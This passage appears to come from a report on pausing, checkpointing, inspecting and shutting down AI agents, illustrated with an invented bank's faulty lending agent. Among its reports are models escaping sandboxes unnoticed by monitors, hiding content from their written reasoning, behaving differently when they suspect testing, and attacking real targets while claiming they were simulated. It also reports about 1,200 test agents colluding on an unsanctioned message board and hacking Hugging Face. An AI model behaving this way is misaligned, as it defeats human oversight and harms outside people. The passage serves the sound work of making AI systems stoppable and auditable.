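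The index also does not count the time a person needs to understand the display, during which the algorithm may be paused. Graham and colleagues accept that nobody can follow millions of points in many dimensions. They suggest showing the overall shape and movement of the data, but had not yet tested this on users. If an analyst misreads the display, they can make a change that scores extremely well on the index but ruins five hours of work.

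### Freezing the right moment

A halted program is useful for inspection only if its saved parts are consistent with one another. *IcedTea* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with card payments that pass through several processing steps. An early step records each customer's highest payment so far. Next, a fraud detector keeps a blacklist, and a filter then removes every payment the detector has marked as fraud. A customer called Bob makes a small payment of ¥5,000, and the system begins to drop all his payments.

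An ordinary snapshot taken as the ¥5,000 arrives shows the payment in the early step and an empty blacklist, because the detector has not processed the payment yet. A later snapshot shows Bob on the blacklist and 23 payments marked as fraud, but not which payment led to the blacklisting. Ni and colleagues instead capture the state of each step after it has processed the same payment, so the payment and the blacklisting appear together. Their system also logs enough to replay the run step by step from that moment, even after the run has ended. Investigators need this kind of replay, but it does not restore Bob's payments.

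### Six ways to interrupt an AI agent

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a control system that can intervene at seven points in an agent's work. One "plane" decides what an agent may do, and the other four enforce the decision through the network, user identities, devices and data.

If the bank's agent were confirming an applicant's salary, the seven points would be forming the plan, fetching her file, choosing the email tool, writing the message to her employer, sending it, receiving the reply, and sealing the record of what happened. Sending is the last point at which the system can block the action rather than compensate for it afterwards. Intervening when the agent forms its plan takes fewer resources and gives a wider view, but Tallam notes that current agent software offers the fewest hooks there.

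At each point the system can let the agent continue or use one of six "interruption primitives". The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the invented bank.

| Primitive | What happens | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent stops until a condition is met or a time limit passes | Payment waits while software rechecks the agent's authority |
| Escalate | A person or other higher authority decides, and the agent waits | An officer rules on a £50,000 loan |
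| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | It can read one applicant's file but no others |
| Modify | The system rewrites an action before it takes effect | A reference number replaces an account number in an email |
| Defer | The action goes ahead once a condition holds, and the system decides again if a deadline passes first | Payment waits for the house valuation until Friday |
| Rollback | The agent returns to a checkpoint and the system compensates for its actions since then | The bank withdraws a loan offer and cancels the valuation |

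Tallam argues, without a formal proof, that these six cover every intervention a working system needs. Termination may not be fully covered. Tallam represents a flat refusal as a pause that never ends, but an agent paused forever may still hold valid passwords, and somebody could resume it by mistake. To terminate it properly, the bank would also have to revoke its permissions. Modify complicates inspection because the agent carries on as if it had proposed the rewritten action itself. Unless the log contains both versions, a later reader will attribute the system's edit to the agent.

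Rollback needs the most support from the surrounding software. For every action with an outside effect, the designers need a second action that cancels it, as withdrawing an offer cancels making one. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and Tallam would require explicit permission in advance for these. The architecture is largely untested. Tallam measured the decision-making component, which takes a few millionths of a second per decision, but did not run the whole design with live agents.

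### Pausing and changing course in practice

LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, already has a pause command. According to its maker, LangChain, the command saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely, so an officer could be asked for approval on Friday and give it on Monday.

Resuming an agent can repeat actions it took before the pause. LangGraph divides an agent's work into nodes, and a resumed node starts again from its beginning, even if it paused at its last line. If a node emails the employer and then waits for the officer's approval, the employer receives a second email when she approves. If the node had paid out the loan before pausing, it would pay twice. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a credit limit to £500 is idempotent, but adding £500 to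 it is not. After a long pause, the agent should also check prices, policies and similar facts again before acting on them.

The officer might want to correct the agent rather than just resume it, for example by telling it that it has been using the wrong person's credit record. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this kind of correction on openly available reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The researchers stopped the models partway through mathematics and programming problems, inserted a correction to the problem, and let them continue. Accuracy fell by as much as 60 per cent when the correction came late.

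When the correction came 30 per cent of the way through, roughly 80 per cent of the errors followed a pattern the researchers call self-doubt, in which the models produced text questioning the correction and then kept working from the old facts. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice, stating that the user had confirmed the change, removed the problem on the easier mathematics sets but not on the harder ones.

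Continuing usually took less computing than starting again, so these models are interruptible by the reasoning behind the interruptibility index. For a loan, the saving is hardly worth the risk that the decision still rests on the wrong record, and the bank would do better to restart the case. It may have no choice with closed commercial models, because the companies' interfaces don't let customers interrupt the model's reasoning. The researchers could not run their test on those models for the same reason.

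### What a checkpoint has to contain

For the bank's original scoring formula, a checkpoint can be small. It needs the applicant's record, the version of the formula and the place in the queue. An agent's state is larger and more scattered:

- the conversation, including instructions, tool results and the model's own earlier text
- pending tool calls, such as a valuation that the agent has ordered but not received
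- permissions and approvals, with their expiry dates
- random seeds, the starting numbers from which software generates its random choices
- files and the memory of any programs the agent has running.

Existing tools save different parts of a running agent's state. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined twelve checkpoint systems for agents. Some, including LangGraph, save the conversation and the agent's progress but not the files. Several coding tools save project files but not the memory of running programs. A few systems save a whole virtual machine, but even these do not restore everything. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) reports that checkpoints of agents operating a web browser include the browser's memory, but restoring them closes existing network connections.

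Partial checkpoints can combine states that never existed at the same time. In an example from *Safe to Resume?*, an agent repairs a security flaw in a file, tests the repair, and notes that the tests passed. Someone then restores the file from before the repair but keeps the conversation from after the test. The agent can now submit the flawed file as if it had passed the tests. This can happen in the coding tool Cline, which lets users restore the files and the task history separately.

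A complete checkpoint can still be out of date. Suppose the bank saves its agent's state at noon, just after an officer has approved a loan, and the agent pays out the loan at 12:05. At 12:10 the system crashes and returns to the noon checkpoint. The restored agent has an approval and no record of a payment, so it pays again. A unique reference number on each payment would prevent this if the payment service rejects numbers it has already seen. If the officer had withdrawn her approval at 12:03, the restored agent would still treat the loan as approved, so the software should check permissions again on every restart.

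Checkpoints also make abuse possible. An agent's decisions can vary between runs, so a bank employee who wants a friend's loan approved could keep restoring the same checkpoint until the agent approves it. Each run would look legitimate by itself. The bank can detect this only if it logs every restoration and restoring a checkpoint doesn't erase the log.

### Why a replay may come out differently

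Restoring a checkpoint returns an algorithm to an earlier state, while a replay reruns the steps that followed. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, treats these as separate operations because a replay can diverge from the original run even after a successful restoration. For example, a house price that the agent looks up may have changed since the first run.

The language model inside the agent is another source of variation. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Saving the random seed should make the picks repeatable. Setting the "temperature" to zero should remove the randomness, because the software then always picks the most probable token.

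In practice neither is enough. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a model produced 80 different answers when given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

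Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 when the computer adds it to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide between them, and all the later text may then change. The wording of an applicant's decision, and occasionally the decision itself, could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at the time.

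Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order stays the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers then matched. The change slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request that needs this method can cut the output of a whole batch by 56 per cent, which may explain why developers mostly keep it for debugging. The method also works only on the same type of chip and the same software version, according to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026). For exact replays, a bank would have to store far more than a seed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the versions of the model and the serving software, the numerical precision, the state of the cache, and the rules for forming batches.

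Recording the model's outputs usually takes fewer resources. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) stores the output of every model call and feeds it back while the ordinary code around it runs again. For the applicant refused at 10:07, this would reproduce the sequence of events, including the arrival of the wrong credit record. To find out what the agent would have decided with the right record, the bank would have to correct the record and call the model again, preferably many times, because no stored output exists for that case. If 94 of 100 such runs approved the loan, the bank could tell her that the mix-up very probably caused the refusal, but it could not be certain.

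## What can a person learn by inspecting a halted decision?

Once the bank has stopped its lending service, the officer can draw on four kinds of evidence about the applicant refused at 10:07. The software may have kept records of its inputs and outputs. Other software can compute an explanation afterwards by varying the inputs and measuring how the score changes. If the bank has access to the model itself, specialists can examine the numbers inside it. If an AI agent made the decision, the model may have written out reasoning as it worked.

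### Records of inputs and actions

A log is a file where software records events, each with a time stamp. It is the best evidence of which data a system used. A good log of the 10:07 refusal would include the application number, the name on the credit record, the version of the formula, the score and the result. If the application is from applicant 71 but the credit record is applicant 70's, the officer has found the fault.

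Whether the log contains that name depends on how a programmer wrote the logging code months earlier. Suppose the program writes each line, such as "fetched credit record for applicant 71", when it sends the request, before any reply arrives. Then every line from 10:00 to 10:20 looks correct but is false. To expose the mix-up, the program has to copy the name from the returned record into the log.

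The best-known recorders of this kind are in aircraft. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots and other autonomous systems carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor data and relevant data about the machine's internal state, so that investigators could work out how and why an accident happened. Much of the idea suits the bank. A recorder separate from the controls can survive a fault in them, and if it runs all the time, nobody has to guess which minute will matter.

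Air accident investigators also have wreckage, maintenance files and a good understanding of how wings and engines behave. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a large language model turns a credit file into a refusal. But unlike the investigators, who cannot repeat the crash, the bank can rerun the same model on the recorded inputs as often as it likes.

The 2026 international guidance on AI agents covers inspection under two principles, auditability and legibility. Auditability means that somebody can reconstruct what an agent did. According to the guidance, regulators and standards bodies increasingly agree that records of an agent's actions should be automatic, detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions, and hard to alter without leaving a trace, and some laws already require such records. Legibility means that operators, users and the people affected can understand the agent's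 plan, its choice of tools and its intermediate steps.

Ten thousand lines of raw log might make a decision auditable, but they would do little to make it easy to understand. One proposal in the guidance is a packet containing a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, and a note on whether the agent complied with policy. The officer would still need to open the raw log lines behind the summary, because whoever designed the packet may not have thought a name on a credit record worth including. The logs also need protection because they contain applicants' financial details.

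Even a complete record of a capable agent's actions can be hard to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this by having models try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what they can reach. A monitoring program checked the models' actions but did not read their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45 per cent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

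Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape in 64 per cent of its runs, and it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that involved the most complicated actions. But a person who reads only a list of actions after a halt has the same kind of evidence as that monitor.

### Explanations computed afterwards

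Suppose the bank's formula is short enough to write down. It estimates the probability of repayment as

p = 0.40 + 0.005 × I − 0.01 × D − 0.06 × M

where I is yearly income in thousands of pounds, D is debts in thousands of pounds, and M is the number of missed payments. The bank lends if p is at least 0.50. The record that the system used at 10:07 shows an income of £30,000, debts of £12,000 and two missed payments, so p = 0.40 + 0.15 − 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.31.

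A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the result. Software finds one by altering the inputs and rerunning the formula. The score would have reached 0.50 with an income of £68,000, or with debts of £5,000 and no missed payments. Both explanations are correct, as are endlessly many others, so the software's designer decides which one the applicant receives.

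Both would be useless to the woman refused at 10:07, because they concern somebody else's record. Her own record shows an income of £45,000, debts of £5,000 and no missed payments, which gives a score of 0.40 + 0.225 − 0.05 = 0.575, enough for a loan. She needs to know that the system would have approved her if it had used her record, but software that varies only income, debts and missed payments will never find that counterfactual.

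Another common method, attribution, divides the score among the inputs, but the result depends on which applicant the record is compared with. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000, owes £8,000 and has missed half a payment, for a score of 0.49. Against that average, the 10:07 record loses 0.05 for income, 0.04 for debts and 0.09 for missed payments, so missed payments look like the main reason for the refusal. The average successful applicant has the same debts and missed payments as the average applicant but earns £60,000. Against that applicant, the record loses 0.15 for income, and income looks like the main reason, although neither the formula nor the record has changed.

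The log and the counterfactual don't explain why the deduction for a missed payment is 0.06. The learning algorithm set that number because it fitted past loans, so the bank would have to study those loans to judge whether the number is sensible.

A formula this short lets anyone check an explanation by arithmetic. A large model may contain billions of numbers, so explanation software often fits a simpler stand-in that gives similar results for cases like the one being explained. The stand-in can match the model's results by a different process. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the decision. Suppose the model lowers the scores of people who live in a certain district, and people there also tend to earn less. A stand-in based on income might predict nearly every refusal and still be unfaithful. The bank could test it by changing the district on an application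 while keeping the income the same. If the model's score changes, the explanation has left out a cause.

### Reading the numbers inside the model

A language model holds a long list of numbers for each token of text and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the numbers in it. Simple units called neurons do much of the adding. Each neuron uses the current list to compute a single number a, its activation, and then adds a × w to the list, where w is the neuron's own fixed list of numbers. If a is close to zero, the neuron adds almost nothing, and if a is negative, it subtracts a multiple of w. An engineer who halts a model on the bank's own servers can copy every activation, but it is difficult to know what the activations mean.

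For years, most researchers thought single neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be interpretable. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate these concepts into more interpretable units, and studied those instead. This creates its own faithfulness problem, because the second model only approximates the first.

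Opinion shifted in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers need no more neurons than autoencoder features to account for a piece of a model's behaviour. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) made a much stronger claim. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

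The 90 per cent figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that it depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, and weakly to sea voyages in general and to steam engines. It has one function if only strong activations count, but may have several if weak ones are included.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), research from Anthropic's fellows programme, supports part of this with a different method. Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of when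 that neuron fires does not mention "John", so an inspector who relied on the description would miss what the neuron does. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so an inspector should not expect to trace the refusal of the loan to a single one.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, tested how well such descriptions match behaviour. AI agents experimented on neurons in another Qwen model and wrote a short description of each. A judge model then predicted from the description alone whether a neuron would fire on a passage, and it was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is easy because random text rarely relates to the neuron's subject.

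The harder test was to switch a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that the judge had estimated from the description. For strongly firing neurons, this repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the procedure could possibly repair. The descriptions evidently capture much of what these neurons do, but they miss about a quarter of the effect, which is a lot to leave out when explaining why somebody was refused a loan.

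There may also be too many activations for a person to interpret. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations at each step, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 per cent. That leaves 320 neurons per layer for each token. In a model with forty such layers, an application of 1,000 tokens would leave 12.8 million activations to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons per token.

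This helps explain how Cammarata can call networks clean while Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says less than 0.01 per cent of top models' workings is understood, a remark that *Media Monitor* (2026) takes from MIT Technology Review. The two are measuring different things. From a neuron labelled "missed payments", the officer can learn that the model registered the missed payments, but not how thousands of neurons combined to make them outweigh a good salary.

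Inspectors can still use neurons for narrower jobs. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. A specialist at the bank might check whether neurons that respond to an applicant's district or ethnicity fire during lending decisions. That requires access to the model's internals, which a bank renting a closed model over the internet doesn't have. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's methods apply to laboratories' unpublished designs, but thinks it reasonable to expect some of the work to carry over.

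Another tool interprets the whole list of numbers at a layer instead of single neurons. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a lens that shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words, including some that never appear in its output. The lens uses Jacobians, tables showing how much a slight change in each earlier number changes each later one. Researchers average these tables over many texts to get one table J per layer. Multiplying the current list h by J gives a ranking of words. If "fraud" ranked high while the bank's agent was writing about debts, the officer would have a reason to search the file for whatever suggested it.

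An average over many texts can be wrong about the one being inspected. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noise from some positions in a text corrupts the average, and that some of the words in a reading are spurious. They offer a preliminary version of the method that filters out both. Even a clean reading shows only that a concept was present. To show that it affected the refusal, an engineer has to suppress the concept, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

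### Reasoning that the model writes out

A reasoning model's "chain of thought", the text it writes before it answers, is the easiest evidence for an officer to read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why it might reveal something about the decision.

One reason a model's written reasoning can show how it decides is necessity. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The model can bring a late result back to an early layer only by writing it out as a token and reading it in again, so a calculation with enough consecutive steps has to pass through the text. The other reason is propensity, since models often write out reasoning even when they could manage without it. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. This tendency is less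 dependable, and changes in training could weaken it. For instance, if developers reward a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the text may become a worse guide to how the model decides.

When an agent decides on a loan, it may well write out its reasoning only because it has a propensity to, and not because it needs to. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any working. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the models AISI had tested before reached 6 minutes at most. Weighing an income against some debts takes far fewer steps, so an agent could have settled on a refusal before writing a word, and the reasoning that followed might have played no part in it.

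AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

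Researchers can test whether written reasoning is faithful by adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, though both models are now old. Korbak and colleagues point out that such tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate reasoning a model needs to write out from reasoning it merely tends to write out, so written reasoning may be more faithful on problems a model can't solve without it.

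Researchers can also edit the reasoning and let the model continue. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* describes an experiment on covert actions, such as secretly withholding information from a user. When the researchers removed passages in which the model had written that it might be under test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. These changes show that the written reasoning affected the model's actions.

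The same experiment suggests that models may behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Such suspicion is now common. In one of the tests behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended.

Anthropic looked for the same thing inside the model. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43 per cent of transcripts, and three earlier models in 32 to 36 per cent. cheema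 objects that Anthropic does not report how much the choices changed or in which direction. Without this information, a bank that tested an agent on dummy applicants could not know how far to trust the results for real ones.

When something has gone wrong, written reasoning can show investigators how a model justified its actions, as it did after an incident in July 2026. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Its written reasoning included the justification that the targets were simulated.

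Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, then ran the model in simulated copies of the original test. The model again frequently wrote that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this claim. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it wrote that an attack would harm real people. The investigators could therefore establish what justification the model tended to write, but they had good reason to doubt that it fully explained why the model attacked.

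Written reasoning is still useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective at detecting misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. If the bank's agent writes "her record shows two missed payments" about an applicant who has never missed one, the officer has found a mix-up, even if that sentence played no part in the refusal. She should check the text against the log before relying on it.

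### What does a halt add to inspection afterwards?

In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues divide AI oversight into auditing models before use, monitoring them while they run, and investigating incidents afterwards. Inspecting a halted decision falls between monitoring and investigation, because the process has stopped but its work is unfinished.

A halt adds little for much of the evidence, which can be stored or recomputed. The log is as readable at 18:00 as it was at 10:20, and the bank can store the written reasoning. The activations depend only on the model's fixed numbers and the text it has processed, so an engineer who has kept both can recompute them a week later, apart from small rounding differences. A halt matters most for things nobody arranged to save, such as a temporary file or the contents of a queue.

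A halted agent can also answer questions. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better when researchers asked models follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning that the models wrote in response. The officer should question a copy restored from a checkpoint, because the questions become part of the text from which the agent continues. An agent that has just answered three questions about an applicant's district may decide the applicant's case differently. The agent also writes its answers after the halt, so they may not match how it was deciding before. The attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues observed show how far a model's answers can depart from its behaviour.

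The clearest benefit of a halt is still that it stops pending decisions from taking effect, so the officer can put in the right credit record and pay out the loan that morning.

An auditor who inspects the decisions afterwards has more time and more cases to compare. The officer has to be quick because ten more people join the queue every minute, and one odd refusal may just be an unusual case. An auditor with all 200 decisions can see that each one matches the previous person's record. Finished decisions are also easier to judge, because an agent halted just after writing "refuse, debts too high" might have been about to check the figure and correct itself.

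The officer can keep the service stopped just because the two names don't match, and leave the auditor to judge whether it is fair for a missed payment to count for 0.06.

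## How can a process spread over many agents and services be stopped?

The loan officer's stop button was enough when one program did all the lending, but an AI agent gives instructions to other software, which can keep carrying them out after the agent has halted.

Suppose the bank now uses an agent, and at 9:00 the faulty update makes it judge each applicant on the previous person's credit record. The officer notices at 11:00. By then the agent has emailed 30 refusals and 12 offers. It has paid out two loans and scheduled a payment service to send the other ten, worth £200,000 in total, at noon. It has ordered house valuations from a surveying firm, whose own agent has booked the visits. It has also delegated salary checks to a helper agent, which has written to employers and will restart the lending agent whenever an employer replies.

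The officer halts the harness, the software that runs the lending agent's loop, and her screen shows that the agent has stopped. The £200,000 still leaves the bank at noon, and at 12:20 an employer's reply starts a new copy of the agent.

### Where a halt can take effect

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compares stopping an AI agent with stopping older machinery. Anyone can stop an escalator by pressing a red button. A chemical plant has to shut down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process contains. On a railway, one stopped train affects the trains behind it, so drivers and controllers have to coordinate. Stopping an agent can involve all these difficulties at once, because its work is divided among models, tools, cloud services and companies.

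A model asked to send an email only produces a request. Nothing happens until a program with access to the email account carries it out. Someone can therefore force a halt, whatever the model writes, by revoking a password, closing an account or cutting a connection. But several programs carry out such requests, including the harness, the connectors that link it to tools, and the services at the other end. Perez distinguishes soft stops, which take away an agent's permissions or tools, from hard stops, which revoke its identity and authorisations. Hardware can also enforce a stop. The table applies these ideas to the invented bank.

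| Site of the halt | Who controls it | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer | New text and requests from that model | Scheduled payments, and helpers that use another company's model |
| Harness | The bank | The lending agent's loop | Helpers, and work that other services have accepted |
| Tool permissions (soft stop) | The bank | One kind of action, such as payments | The agent, which can still send letters |
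| Identity and passwords (hard stop) | The bank and the services that recognise them | New requests under that identity | Accepted instructions, and helpers with their own identities |
| Outside service | The payment service or the surveying firm | Work waiting there | The agent, which may place the same order elsewhere |
| Servers and chips | The cloud company | All computing on those machines, faulty or not | Anything running on other machines |

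Perez writes that the developer, the deployer (here the bank) and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of a system, but none can stop all of it. The person who notices the danger may not control any site. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account. Similarly, a surveyor who sees that an order names the wrong owner can refuse to visit the house, but she can't halt the lending agent.

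The 2026 international guidance on AI agents recommends that the mechanism for stopping an agent work independently of the agent's reasoning. If the bank adds "stop when an officer tells you to" to the agent's instructions, whether the agent stops depends on the text the model produces next. But if the payment service rejects the agent's password, the agent can't pay anyone through that service, whatever the model writes.

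Many autonomous systems seem to lack such controls. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In 35 incidents involving autonomous systems, a stop was possible in principle but absent, and in 30 of those someone would have had to build the technical means to stop the system. Only six of the 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so this is weak evidence about software like the bank's.

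### Closing down the lending agent

A halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of these in turn. At 11:00 the officer has an hour before the payments go out, so she could work in this order:

1. Remove every agent's permission to start other agents. Otherwise a new copy may appear while she is stopping the old one.
2. Halt the lending agent and then its helper. If the helper disappeared first, the lending agent might treat the salary checks as a failed task and delegate them again.
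3. Cancel the ten payments at the payment service, using the bank's own access.
4. Ask the surveying firm to halt the valuations, and wait for it to confirm.
5. Save the agents' state and logs, then revoke their identities and passwords.
6. Write to the applicants.

The order of the steps depends on the deadlines. If she had noticed at 11:59, she should have cancelled the payments first, even though an agent that was still running might have scheduled them again. If she had revoked the passwords first, the payment service might have let accepted payments go ahead while locking the account that the bank needs to cancel them.

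Rollback should generally undo the latest step first. The agent made each offer before it scheduled the payment, so the bank should cancel the payment before it withdraws the offer. If the bank withdrew the offer first, a mistake could send out money without an agreement. Rollback across several organisations also needs their cooperation. The surveying firm may charge for cancelled visits, and the bank can't simply take back the two loans it has already paid into accounts elsewhere.

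Some effects can't be undone. Employers now know which of their staff wanted to borrow money, and a second email can't change that. Perez imagines a much more serious case, in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, and their output takes days to recover.

### Keeping track of delegated work

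The officer could follow her list only because she knew that the helper and the surveying firm's agent existed. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider markets in which many agents trade and delegate tasks to one another. They argue that the power to interrupt single agents has to come with reliable tracking of every sub-process those agents have started or delegated elsewhere. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would have an unforgeable identifier tied to a legal owner. A tamper-resistant log would let overseers trace a harmful outcome back to the decision that caused it.

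If an agent delegates to three others, and each new agent does the same for two more rounds, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents. An officer who can see only her own agent and its direct helpers knows about four of them. Even if she had a complete list, her order to stop might not reach every agent. If each agent independently has a 99 per cent chance of receiving it, the chance that all 40 do is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 per cent. The officer therefore needs confirmation that each agent has stopped, preferably from the software that runs it, because a log entry showing that she sent the order is weak evidence that they stopped.

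Tomašev and colleagues designed their tracking for a sandbox, meaning a controlled market where every agent must register. The surveying firm's agent isn't in such a market, and the bank has no right to a list of that agent's helpers unless a contract gives it that right. They also proposed the design without testing whether the tracking could keep up with agents that delegate thousands of tasks.

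Expiring permissions could help with agents that nobody can reach. Suppose a helper's password expires every five minutes unless the bank renews it. Even if a stop order never reaches the helper, the bank can stop renewing the password, and the helper will lose its access within five minutes. But a broken connection at the bank would also halt all the helpers, including those working properly.

An organisation also has to be able to restart a process it has halted. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe resumption procedures in case analysis shows that an interruption was unwarranted. At the bank, the agent's checkpoint from 11:00 lists ten scheduled payments, but the officer has since cancelled them all, so the payment service has none. If the agent resumed from the checkpoint alone, it might tell ten applicants to expect money that wasn't coming. Before the restart, somebody has to compare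 the checkpoint with the records of every outside service. The bank also needs to keep the employers' replies that arrived during the halt. It could then restart the salary checks first and restore the permission to make payments last.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. (This was separate from the Claude Mythos 5 incident during AISI's tests.) The company meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated afterwards with Redwood Research and published its findings in August. Perez reports that the investigators found the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand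 how the automated scorer worked. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, which the company did not name.

The first public account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its goal in the test. If that had been right, halting one agent would have been enough. Isolation matters because it keeps stopping a process that simple. Once agents share messages, anything one agent has worked out may already be in the text that hundreds of others are continuing from, and halting that agent doesn't remove it. An order to stop is also less likely to reach every agent when there are many. If 1 per cent of agents miss it, about twelve out of 1,200 keep going. The figures do not show how many of the 700 would have attacked without the message board, because some might have found a way to Hugging Face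 on their own.

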